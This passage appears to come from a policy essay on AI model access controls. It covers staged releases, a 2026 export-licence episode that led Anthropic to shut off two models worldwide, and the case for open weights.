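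Developers have tried some of these options. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). That gave Mozilla time to fix hundreds of bugs in Firefox. Z.ai applied the same idea much more briefly, delaying GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing it in full.

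Verified access can also go badly wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two of its models available to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Open-weight models that users had already downloaded could not have been switched off this way. Alexander and the companies behind the July letter see this independence as a main reason for open weights. It should be counted as a benefit, even though it is hard to measure in lives.
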